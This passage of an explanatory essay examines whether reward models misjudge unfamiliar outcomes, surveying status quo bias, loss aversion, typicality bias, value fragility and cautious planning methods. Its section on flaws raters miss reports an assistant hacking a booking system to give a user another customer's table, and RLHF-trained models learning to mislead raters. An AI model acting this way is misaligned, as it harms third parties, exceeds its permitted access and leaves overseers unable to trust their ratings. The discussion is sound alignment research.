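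Bukharin and colleagues found that answers written to get undeservedly high scores from one reward model rarely got them from others. This suggests that the errors were mostly specific to each model, although the result follows partly from their method, which searched for answers that a second reward model scored low.

Aouad and colleagues have already collected much of the data for a best-of-N comparison. They gathered 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and scored them with both the proxies and the gold model. If researchers added a measure of unfamiliarity, they could compare the top-scoring answers with random answers that are equally unfamiliar. But these answers came from the same language model that supplied the proxies' training data, so few are likely to be very unfamiliar. Testing the claim on less familiar answers would require other sources.

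## Checking the human judgments for status quo bias and loss aversion

A reward model can match human judgments perfectly and still be wrong if the people who made them misjudged the outcomes, as Maria did on her first visits to the Korean restaurants. Call the rating a person gives during data collection the label, and the rating they would give with more time, information and experience their considered judgment. The reward model's error against considered judgment is then the sum of two errors:

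predicted value − considered judgment = (predicted value − label) + (label − considered judgment).

Tests that treat ordinary human ratings as the true value measure only the reward model's error relative to those ratings. If the ratings for unfamiliar outcomes are 6 points too low, a reward model that scores those outcomes 4 points above the ratings still underestimates their value by 2 points.

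### Four ways to favor the present

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs because it is current. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) describes a small West German town that had to move to make way for a strip mine. Planners offered scores of layouts for the new site, and the townspeople chose one with winding streets much like the ones they already had.

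Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Someone who turns down a coin flip that pays €6 on heads and costs €5 on tails is probably loss-averse, because the stakes are too small for ordinary caution about risk to explain the refusal.

The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more for giving up an object than one would pay to acquire it. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) gives the example of an economist who bought Bordeaux at low prices years ago. A bottle bought for $10 would now fetch $200 at auction, but the economist will neither sell at that price nor buy another bottle.

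Omission bias is a preference for inaction over action, even when inaction does more harm. A parent might refuse a vaccine that seriously harms one child in 10,000, even though the disease would seriously harm two in 10,000.

Omission bias and status quo bias usually favor the same option. But if a lease ends unless the tenant renews it, status quo bias favors renewing and omission bias favors letting it end. Loss aversion may cause both the endowment effect and status quo bias. Any change brings some gains and some losses, so a person who gives the losses extra weight will tend to prefer the status quo.

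### The founding experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. Some students saw a neutral version of each decision, and others saw a version that described one option as the existing arrangement. One question offered a college job on the East Coast and another on the West Coast. In the neutral version, 74% chose the East Coast job. That share was 80% when the East Coast job was described as their current one, and 21% when the West Coast job was.

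Most of the effects were smaller. Across all the questions, two lines summarized the results:

- share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version
- share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

Making one of two equally popular options the status quo therefore shifts the vote from an even split to about 59 to 41 in its favor. Unpopular options gain the most in relative terms. An option that 10% would choose in the neutral version gets about 25% as the status quo.

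The students' choices had no consequences, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at Harvard employees' health plans. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43% of people who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of recent enrollees of the same age. In a typical year, fewer than 4% of employees changed plans.

Kahneman and colleagues gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class at Cornell and let them sell the mugs to the other students. Because chance decided who got a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Four rounds of trading produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 sales. The typical owner wanted at least $5.25, and the typical buyer would pay no more than about $2.50.

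A follow-up with 77 students is more informative about reward models. Sellers owned a mug and named the lowest price they would take for it. Choosers had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers offered.

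People who compare two chatbot answers are like the choosers, since they own neither answer and give nothing up. In another experiment Kahneman and colleagues describe, 56% of students who had been given a pen preferred it to chocolate, compared with 24% of the others, but the owners did not rate pens as any more attractive. Ratings may therefore be free of a bias that affects choices. For most comparisons, such as two recipes or two explanations of a theorem, the endowment effect gives little reason to expect biased labels. The risk is greater when one answer describes the world roughly as it is and the other describes a change to it.

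### Replications and the dispute over loss aversion

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. Answers to three showed the bias. It was strongest in a question about dividing a public safety budget, where the odds of choosing an allocation were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the current one as when another was. Answers to a question about the color of a new car showed little sign of the bias, although the original study had found a clear effect.

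The buyer could change the color just by telling the dealer and knew exactly what the new color would be, whereas changing jobs or budgets can involve hidden costs and surprises. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, but their experiment didn't vary costs or uncertainty, so it can't confirm the explanation.

Loss aversion is more contested. Researchers usually report it as a coefficient λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, so λ = 1 means no loss aversion. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. An earlier meta-analysis of 17 studies of risky choices, by Walasek and colleagues, found 1.31. When Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the larger dataset using only lotteries with gains and losses of equal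 size, presented in no particular order, they got 1.07, not significantly different from 1.

*The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2017) reviews the evidence and concludes that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) summarizes the criticism that inertia could produce both the endowment effect and status quo bias, even if people give losses no special weight. Risky bets provide better evidence of loss aversion, but mainly when the stakes matter and refusing the bet isn't just the default. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* that Gal and Rucker's conclusion was overstated, though they thought the broader message worthwhile.

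Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) give the most extensive reply in *Moderating Loss Aversion*. Critics had complained that the evidence came mostly from students, so Mrkva and colleagues surveyed 17,720 people in five samples, including more than 3,000 millionaires. They found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, even with stakes of a few euros.

Part of this result may come from how the researchers posed the question. In one task, each coin flip could win €6 or lose an amount that rose from €2 to €7 in €1 steps. The researchers divided 6 by the smallest loss a person refused. Someone with no firm opinion who accepted the three smallest losses and refused the three largest would score 6/5, or 1.2, and count as loss-averse. According to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, Zeif and Yechiam reproduced the finding in 2022 with the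 original method. But they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 people, where they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order.

In the surveys, car buyers who knew more about fuel economy were less loss-averse about it, but not about comfort. Mrkva and colleagues think that people who know little about a subject construct their preferences on the spot and tend to think of the losses first. If so, raters should be most loss-averse about the outcomes they have the least experience with. But earlier studies of experience had mixed results. Experienced dealers in trading cards were less loss-averse than beginners, while experienced traders of stocks and options were more loss-averse.

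### What these biases do to a label

Suppose a proposed change brings gains worth G and losses worth L, compared with life today. If considered judgment gives them equal weight, the change is worth G − L. A loss-averse rater labels it G − λL, so the label's error is

(G − λL) − (G − L) = −(λ − 1) × L.

This is negative whenever λ is above 1 and the change involves any loss. For a change with gains of 10 and losses of 6, whose true value is 4, the three estimates of λ give very different labels:

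| Source of λ | λ | Label | Error in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −1.7 | −5.7 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | +2.1 | −1.9 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | +3.6 | −0.4 |

With the highest estimate, the rater would reject a beneficial change. With the lowest, the bias would hardly matter.

The error from loss aversion grows with the size of the losses, and outcomes far from the status quo usually change more of what people now have. A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would therefore underestimate those outcomes the most, whereas the common claim is that reward models overestimate unfamiliar outcomes. This applies only to outcomes that are unfamiliar because they are far from the status quo. An essay in an unusual style about an ordinary day involves no loss, so loss aversion gives no reason to expect a low label for it. The error also cancels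 out when people compare two changes with equal losses.

The derivation assumes that considered judgment gives losses no extra weight. If losing something really hurts more than gaining it pleases, the extra weight belongs in the true value, and the label is right.

Research on affective forecasting, which compares the feelings people predict with the feelings they later report, suggests that some of the extra weight people give to losses is a mistake. As Mrkva and colleagues note, Kermer and colleagues proposed in 2006 that people appear loss averse because they overestimate how much losses will affect them. Gamblers in that study expected losses to hurt more than they actually did. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors expected to be much less happy for years if they failed to get tenure, but former candidates who had been turned down were about as happy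 as those who had succeeded.

The tenure study compared different people rather than following the same people through the change. People also don't adapt to everything, and long unemployment or severe disability can lower life satisfaction for years. The same research also finds that people overestimate how long good events will please them. A rater who expects to love an unfamiliar city for decades may give it too high a label. Forecasting errors therefore lower the labels for changes people dread and raise them for changes people look forward to.

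### When caution is reasonable

A preference for the status quo isn't necessarily a bias. Moving house costs money, a new system may fail in ways that nobody predicted, and an arrangement that has lasted has been shown to work. The Harvard data contain a likely example. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan in 1985 that still let members choose their own physician, 466 of its members moved to it, far more than switched to any competing plan. Some of the people who stayed with Blue Cross year after year may have done so to keep a doctor they trusted.

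*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to distinguish status quo bias from good reasons for preferring the present state. If people think that increasing some quantity would be bad and that reducing it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level is about the best one. For example, raters might say that a school year of 200 days would be worse than the present 180, and that 160 would be worse too. They may have a good explanation, such as a curriculum designed for 180 days. If they have none, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

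One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions is close to a reversal test with numerical answers. Some students imagined running a firm in an old office building and said how much extra rent they would pay for a better-located new one. Others imagined already being in the new building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. In both cases, the new landlord would cover the cost of moving. On a common scale, the first group would pay 10.1% of the rent, and the second would need a cut of 22.4%.

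Let v be the lasting advantage of the new building, T the real cost of moving and b the bias. People in the old building should offer v − T − b, and people in the new one should demand v + T + b. Half the sum of the two answers gives v = 16.25%, and half the difference gives T + b = 6.15%. Each group undervalued the building it wasn't in by about 6% of the rent.

The calculation shows that a reversal test measures only the combined effect of T and b, so researchers need separate evidence on the real burden of the change. Here the landlord's offer should have made T small, but students may still have imagined weeks of disruption.

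Real consumers can also differ in ways that a questionnaire rules out. Kahneman and colleagues report a survey of California electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with frequent outages. About 60% of each group ranked their own combination of reliability and price first, and fewer than 6% of each preferred the other group's. This looks like status quo bias in both groups, but the customers with outages may have learned to cope with them, in which case each group could be right about which combination suits it.

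Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test deals with transition costs by using a case where people must act to avoid a change. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people agree to a gene therapy that permanently raises it by just enough to cancel the effect. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were at the start. If they would not try to lower their intelligence to offset the rise, it is hard for them to maintain that higher intelligence would have been bad to begin with. A preference for stability cannot explain that choice, because it would favor offsetting the rise.

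Developers could apply the simpler test to their own labels by asking British and American raters to judge both countries' ways of paying for hospital care. Both groups would read the same descriptions and answer the same question about how well each system works once in place. If each group rated the other's system lower, a reward model trained on either group's labels would reproduce that group's bias toward its own system. Averaging the two sets of labels would cancel the bias if it were equally strong in both, but would not correct a bias against systems that neither group has lived with.

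### A preference for typical text

Raters may also favor familiar wording, a preference that depends on distance from ordinary text, not from the status quo. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who called this preference typicality bias and argued that it is one reason trained language models write so similarly.

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether people found an answer more helpful when a language model without assistant training gave it a higher probability. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the weight on this probability was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A weight of zero would mean no preference for typical text.

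This is strong evidence that readers prefer typical text, but only part of that preference may be a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing tends to be predictable. If readers would still prefer the typical answer after careful thought, the label is accurate. To the extent that the preference is a bias, labels for unusual text are too low, and a reward model trained on them will underestimate such text. This could explain why some reward models give higher scores to frequent words.

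### Flaws that raters miss

Labels can also be too high, because people can't mark down a fault they don't notice. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Google DeepMind researcher Dragan (2024) describes an assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a confirmed reservation and gives a thumbs-up. People can also rate code too highly when it passes its tests but contains a subtle fault that appears only after release.

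Dragan also mentions an experiment in which training on human feedback raised people's ratings while actual performance got worse. It appears to be the one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or each solution to a programming problem, then compared these verdicts with the correct answers. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

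Suppose half of the answers to the reading questions are wrong both before and after training, and people accept right answers as often after training as before. A 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers would then raise the average label by 12 points, even though the answers are no better. A reward model that predicted the new labels perfectly would overestimate the true value by 12 points more than before.

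Raters mislabeled answers because training had selected ones that looked right. This error has little to do with the status quo, since the passages and programs were ordinary. Unfamiliarity could still make it worse, because a rater who knows nothing about a subject will miss more flaws. That rater will also miss some merits, but optimization doesn't favor answers whose merits are hidden.

The two kinds of label error can affect the same outcome. Raters might mark down a plan for a city without cars because it would take something away from people, but also overrate it because they missed a mistake in its budget. Which error is larger depends on the outcome, so developers can't apply the same correction to all unfamiliar outcomes.

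### Language models as labelers

Developers increasingly use language models to produce labels, and these models might copy human biases that are discussed extensively in their training data. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) offered ChatGPT-4o a series of coin flips, each with a gain of $6 and a loss of between $2 and $10. With no abstract in the prompt, the model's loss aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.09. Given the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion in people, λ rose to 1.79. Given the abstract of Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis, which reports almost none, it was 1.04. The effect was much weaker in a Qwen model, where λ was 1.17 with the first abstract and 1.05 with the second.

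The prompt had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so that instruction may explain some of the change. But another experiment without it had a similar result. Its prompts described an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or the opposite, and both models' answers shifted toward whichever behavior was described. The shift was almost the same whether the invented study had 43 participants or 10,583.

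In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on questions with and without a cue designed to trigger a bias. The cues shifted the answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. These figures pool status quo bias with three other biases, including anchoring and the sunk-cost effect, so they don't show how much the models favor the status quo. Prompts that warned against mental shortcuts made these biases slightly worse.

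Neither study asked a model to label answers for a reward model, and both used models from 2024. The results suggest that language models show little loss aversion on their own but will show it when given a description of it. A labeling prompt that explains how users usually react to change could therefore lead a model to rate unfamiliar outcomes lower.

Language models can also make the opposite mistake and overrate very unfamiliar text, such as a story with its words scrambled. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two texts was more creative, one partly trained judge preferred the scrambled version to the original 87% of the time. Every judge in the study passed the same test when asked which text was better, so the error came from the wording of the question as much as from the text.

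### Training methods based on loss aversion

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method with a loss function based on prospect theory, the account of risky choice that made loss aversion famous. KTO trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. It values each answer relative to a reference point, with the value leveling off at both extremes, and developers can give good and bad answers different weights. In the original experiments, with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed a standard method that learns from comparisons.

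These results are almost no evidence about whether reward models overestimate the value of unfamiliar outcomes. The experiments measured how good the trained models were, not whether the marks were too high or too low. KTO's reference point depends on how far the model has moved from its starting version, which is unrelated to how far an outcome is from the world people know. KTO is often run with equal weights on good and bad answers, and it then includes no loss aversion. A developer who raised the weight on bad answers would get a more cautious model whether or not the people who marked the answers were loss-averse.

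## Deciding whether to assume that unfamiliar outcomes are worse

Measurements so far don't show that reward models consistently overestimate the value of unfamiliar outcomes, but developers could still assume that they do. This assumption, called an asymmetric prior, is that an unfamiliar outcome is more likely to be worse than estimated than to be better. It lowers the estimate before there is any evidence about that particular outcome. The argument for it comes mostly from writing about value learning, where outcomes are states of the world rather than answers to a prompt. Its premises are that human values are fragile, that people have already shaped the present world to suit themselves, and that some losses are permanent.

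### Fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, stated the first premise in *Value is Fragile* (2009), which is that human value has many parts and a future that lacks just one of them could be worthless. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A reward model that left out this dislike would greatly overestimate the value of that future.

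When a reward omits a quality that people value, the harm depends on how far that quality can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a site that recommends content. The site's value is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the first two raises them to about 7.1 each and drives the others to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is 14.1, which is worse but not catastrophic. Their proof that the loss can be unlimited requires an omitted quality that can fall far below zero.

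Even a system with a complete list of values can trade them off wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a restaurant and optimizes for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many cheap meals as it can and leave customers very unhappy.

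Their starkest result concerns a world described by continuous quantities. Developers test the AI's value function on sampled states and accept it only if it rarely differs from human values by more than a small amount. However strict they make this test, some function will pass it and still lead a powerful optimizer to the worst possible state. The proof modifies the human value function by adding a spike at the worst state, narrow enough that the test hardly ever samples it.

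This proves that such a function exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. As Cross and colleagues say, estimating that probability would require a prior over the functions that training might produce. A function with an equally narrow dip at the best state would also pass the test, yet it would do almost no harm. Fragility therefore makes overestimates more harmful than underestimates, but not more common.

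Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that learned models make the kind of error Yudkowsky describes, in which a value is left out entirely. A child drawing a face from memory might make it look badly wrong by leaving out the nose, but an image generator trained on many photographs almost never does this. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory could forget boredom, but a model trained on a great many human judgments would more plausibly give boredom slightly the wrong weight.

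Defenders of fragility can reply that small errors matter once optimization is strong enough. Two value functions may agree on familiar cases but diverge over the much larger space that a powerful optimizer searches, so that the best state according to one is no better than a random state according to the other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people's values also differ slightly, so without some limit, this argument would imply that almost anyone else's ideal future is worthless to you. He thinks many people's ideal futures would be much better than that. If so, defenders of fragility need to explain which differences are harmful.

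The size of an error in a reward function is a poor guide to the damage it does, because even a small error can change which plan is best. In a constructed example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent has to pass through an intermediate state to reach a very valuable goal. If its reward function gives the intermediate state even a small reward, the agent earns the most reward by staying there forever.

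### A world that people have already arranged

The second premise is that the present state of the world reflects what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it. Its instructions don't mention the vase, but a person, Alice, has been walking around the room, and the vase is intact. If someone who didn't care about vases had an even chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would survive ten crossings only about one time in a thousand. The vase would almost always survive if Alice took care to avoid it, so finding it intact is strong evidence that she wants it whole.

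Their algorithm applies this reasoning to every feature of the room. For a candidate reward function, it simulates how Alice might have acted and calculates the probability that the room would end up as the robot finds it. It then searches for the reward function that makes this probability highest, starting from a mild prior.

In small grid worlds, the robot avoided the vase with this method and with two simpler methods that penalize change. The methods differed in a test where the right action was to change something. A toy train needed a new battery to keep running, and the robot's instructions didn't mention the train. With either change penalty, the robot left the batteries alone and the train stopped. With the new method, the robot inferred from a used battery and a running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so it replaced the battery. The present state can therefore be evidence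 in favor of a change, which a general discount on unfamiliar outcomes would not account for.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the present state as a kind of choice that people have made. A carpet with no footprints, for example, suggests that they chose not to walk on it. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the method to simulated robots, which learned to reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of someone performing it.

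The inference works only for things that people could have affected. In another grid world, the robot broke a vase that stood where Alice would never have walked. Shah and colleagues also note that people need oxygen but didn't put it in the atmosphere, so the algorithm would not learn to protect oxygen. Likewise, the persistence of an incurable disease is no evidence that people want it.

The method also assumes that Alice reached the present state by pursuing her goals, so the reward function it infers will very probably give that state the highest reward. Because this ranking follows from the assumption, it is not independent evidence that other states are worse.

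### Random changes and planned ones

If people have arranged the world well, a large random change should usually make it worse. The biologist Ronald Fisher made a similar argument about evolution in 1930. In Fisher's geometric model, an organism is a point in a space of n traits, and its fitness falls with its distance d from the best point. A random mutation of size r is beneficial with probability of about

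1 − Φ(r√n / 2d),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table gives this probability for 100 traits.

| Size of the random change | Beneficial if the optimum is 1 away | Beneficial if the optimum is 10 away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 38% |

The argument is strong when applied to the world only if the present is already close to the best that people could have. If the present is far from that, even the largest change in the table would help more than a third of the time.

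Planners also choose their changes rather than drawing them at random. Suppose value is minus the squared distance from the optimum, and the optimum is 1 away. A random change of size 0.2 lowers value by 0.04 on average, but the best of 100 such changes would raise it by about 0.06. At size 0.6, even the best of 100 random changes would lower value by about 0.06, while a change aimed straight at the optimum would raise it by 0.84. The result depends mainly on how well the planner knows which direction is better.

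Many large changes in history have been improvements. The share of children who die before the age of five has fallen from about two in five in 1800 to about one in 25 today, largely because of deliberate changes such as vaccination and clean water. Other deliberate changes have been disastrous, such as China's Great Leap Forward, which led to famine. Examples can't show whether such changes are good or bad on average, because societies tend to keep the changes that work and abandon many that don't.

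A more basic objection is that a low true value isn't an estimation error. If a reward model predicts that a random change of size 0.6 will lower value by 0.36, and such changes do lower it by that much on average, the model's average signed error is zero. Subtracting a further penalty would make the model underestimate these changes. A model whose predictions revert to the training average would overestimate them, but developers would then need to correct this reversion, which would also raise the model's scores for unfamiliar outcomes that are better than average.

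### Losses that can't be undone

Suppose a city is considering a change that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 a year for ten years. If the city can undo the change after a year, it gains 100 in the good case and loses 10 in the bad one, for an average of +45. If the change is permanent, the average is 0. The city should prefer the reversible version even though its estimates of the yearly effect are unbiased and symmetrical.

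This is a good reason to try things on a small scale first, but not to think that the estimate is too high, because a calculation that includes the city's later options already counts the full disadvantage of permanence. A reward model that scores only the first year would wrongly rate the two versions equally.

Permanence doesn't always favor the status quo either. If a species is dying out, waiting is the choice that the city can't reverse.

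### Choosing by a lower bound

A proposal from an AI-safety discussion forum would make a value learner choose plans more cautiously. The learner keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and what people want, and each hypothesis predicts a value for each plan. Choosing the plan with the highest average prediction exposes the learner to the optimizer's curse, so it instead chooses the plan with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the value that a plan has, for example, a 99.9% probability of reaching.

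The bound becomes stricter as the number of options grows. With 500,000 possible goals, each with its own independent mean and spread, the value learner would use roughly the 99.9999% bound. It would therefore stay near states it has good information about. If a plan outside that region looked promising, it would look for a safe way to learn more with little effort, often by asking people, before trying the plan.

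The proposal comes with an example. Plan A is worth +1 for sure. Plan B is worth −1,000,000,000 if a bad hypothesis is true and +10,000,002 otherwise. The bad hypothesis has a probability of about 1%, and the example gives plan B an average value of about 1.98, so a value learner that maximized the average would choose B. But that average requires a probability of 1/101, or about 0.990%:

(1/101) × (−1,000,000,000) + (100/101) × 10,000,002 ≈ 1.98.

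If plan B's chance of the bad result is exactly 1%, its average is −99,998, so maximizing the average favors A. The example's 99% lower bound for B, −1,000,000,000, is correct at that probability. If the chance is 1/101, however, B has slightly more than a 99% chance of the good result, so its 99% lower bound is +10,000,002, and the cautious rule would choose B, as maximizing the average does. With a 99.9% lower bound, the cautious rule would choose A while maximizing the average would still choose B, which is the contrast the example is meant to show.

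The corrected example still supports caution, because raising the probability of the bad hypothesis by about one in a billion would make A the better plan on average, and nobody could know that probability so precisely. But the example supports investigating even more strongly. A value learner that could find out which hypothesis was true before acting would have an expected gain of about 9.9 million, so it would have reason to investigate even if its estimates weren't pessimistic.

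The lower bound can also be far too cautious when the uncertainty is symmetrical. Suppose the values of two plans are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar plan, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for the unfamiliar one. The 99.9999% lower bound is about 4.75 standard deviations below the mean, which is 0.5 for the familiar plan and −1.8 for the unfamiliar one. The rule picks the familiar plan, though the unfamiliar one has about a 98% chance of being better.

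Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, raises the opposite worry, that this kind of caution may fail where people need it most. An optimizer that searches a large space will tend to find places where it is wrongly confident. Learning can also remove its caution. Suppose developers define human values by reference to the brain, but get the definition wrong. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is careful and listens to people. After studying brains, it becomes certain that the definition favors giving everyone heroin, and it no longer treats people's objections as evidence. Its estimate of what the definition favors is now accurate, so a lower bound on that estimate gives no protection.

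### What ordinary shrinkage does

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse that doesn't assume the worst. It combines each score with a prior for the true value. If true values have mean m and variance 1, and the score adds independent, normally distributed noise with variance s², the best estimate is

m + (score − m) / (1 + s²).

The estimate is 0.8 times as far from the mean as the score is when s = 0.5, and 0.2 times as far when s = 2. The next table compares this estimate with a lower bound two standard deviations below it, for m = 0.

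| Score | Noise (s) | Shrunken estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.5 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| +3 | 2 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| −3 | 0.5 | −2.4 | −3.3 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.6 | −2.4 |

Shrinkage pulls high scores down and low scores up. An unfamiliar outcome with a score of −3 is probably better than its score suggests, because a score that low is probably partly due to bad luck. The lower bound, by contrast, reduces the estimate in every row.

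A symmetrical prior is enough to make a system cautious about high scores. In the earlier example with 90 familiar answers and 10 unfamiliar ones, the answer with the highest raw score was unfamiliar about 68% of the time. If the developer shrinks the scores first, an unfamiliar answer ranks first less than once in a thousand tries. Scores for unfamiliar answers carry less information, so a high one is less convincing, even though the developer hasn't assumed that those answers are worse.

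Shrinkage requires the right mean and noise level, and Arbital warns that a wide search will exploit mistakes in either. If the developer thinks the noise level s is 0.5 for unfamiliar answers when it is really 2, they will shrink a score of +5 to 4 instead of 1.

A lower estimate than this requires another assumption, such as a lower mean for unfamiliar outcomes. If m = −1, a score of +3 with s = 2 becomes −0.2 instead of +0.6. The mean might instead be higher, for example for answers from a much better language model. If m = +2, the same formula gives +2.2.

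Another possibility is that a few unfamiliar outcomes are much worse than their scores. If one in a hundred is 100 points worse than its score, the developer should subtract 1 point from the estimate for every unfamiliar outcome. Hidden benefits of the same size and frequency would cancel this out, so the subtraction is justified only if the hidden harms outweigh the hidden benefits.

The remaining possibility is that people dislike the risk itself. They may prefer a guaranteed value of 1 to an even chance of 0 or 3, even though the gamble averages 1.5. This preference can be reasonable even if the estimates are unbiased.

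### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that avoids unfamiliar terrain without a prior that the terrain is bad. The system treats a written reward function only as evidence of what its designer wants, and as reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never considers lava, so the reward function doesn't penalize it.

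The method has four steps:

1. The robot records the reward function it received and the training map for which the designer wrote it.
2. For each possible true reward function, it calculates how well the behavior produced by the written function would have served the designer on that map. The better the behavior, the more likely the designer was to write that function. In the formula, the likelihood is proportional to exp(β × average true reward), where a larger β means a more skilled designer.
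3. It combines this likelihood with a prior to get a probability for each possible true reward function. The training map has no lava, so the robot learns nothing about the reward for lava, and this keeps its whole prior range.
4. It draws a sample of possible reward functions and chooses the path whose reward is highest in the worst case.

Suppose the direct path crosses one cell of lava and is otherwise worth 2 points more than a detour. In the sample, the reward for lava is −5, 0 or +5. The direct path is better by 2 points on average, so a robot that maximized the average would cross the lava. In the worst case the direct path is 3 points worse, so this robot, which plans for the worst case, takes the detour. The possible rewards are symmetrical around zero, so all the pessimism comes from the fourth step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note that maximizing the expected reward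 amounts to using the average reward function and ignoring the uncertainty.

The experiment used training maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps with 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave different readings for lava, and one of them identified it as the target. In both versions, a robot that took its reward function literally entered lava cells in a larger share of runs than one that used the new method.

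The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each type of terrain produced a different pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The new method still avoided lava about as well as before. Both approaches did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known types. For the robot that took its reward function literally, this was because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The new method did worse because it considered only reward functions that were weighted sums of the 50 numbers, and the classifier's output isn't a weighted sum of them. That made it harder to find a reward function that matched the behavior on the training map and to work out how uncertain to be about the reward.

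These tests can't show whether a robot should generally avoid unfamiliar terrain, because the unfamiliar terrain in them was always harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. If unfamiliar cells in the example above were worth either −5 or +5, crossing would be better on average unless more than 70% of them were worth −5.

Worst-case planning also requires a reference point. Suppose action A beats action B by 10 points under nine of ten sampled reward functions and loses by 1 point under the tenth. If B counts as zero under every function, A's worst case is −1 and the robot chooses B. If A counts as zero, B's worst case is −10 and the robot chooses A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behavior on the training map worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to it. Using the robot's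 starting state as the reference builds in a preference for the status quo, because the robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled functions. This differs somewhat from planning for the worst case. If an unfamiliar path is worth between 5 and 15 and a familiar one is worth exactly 1, a worst-case planner takes the unfamiliar path, while a planner that only minimizes variance takes the familiar one.

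### Data that would justify an asymmetric prior

To show that unfamiliar outcomes are worse on average than estimated, researchers would need predictions made before the outcomes happened. They could collect predictions about real changes, such as new school schedules or transport systems, and choose which changes to study without looking at the predictions. Programs that start in some towns before others, in random order, would be especially useful because the towns still waiting show what would have happened without the program. After people had lived with a change for a few years, the researchers would compare those people's considered judgment of it with the prediction.

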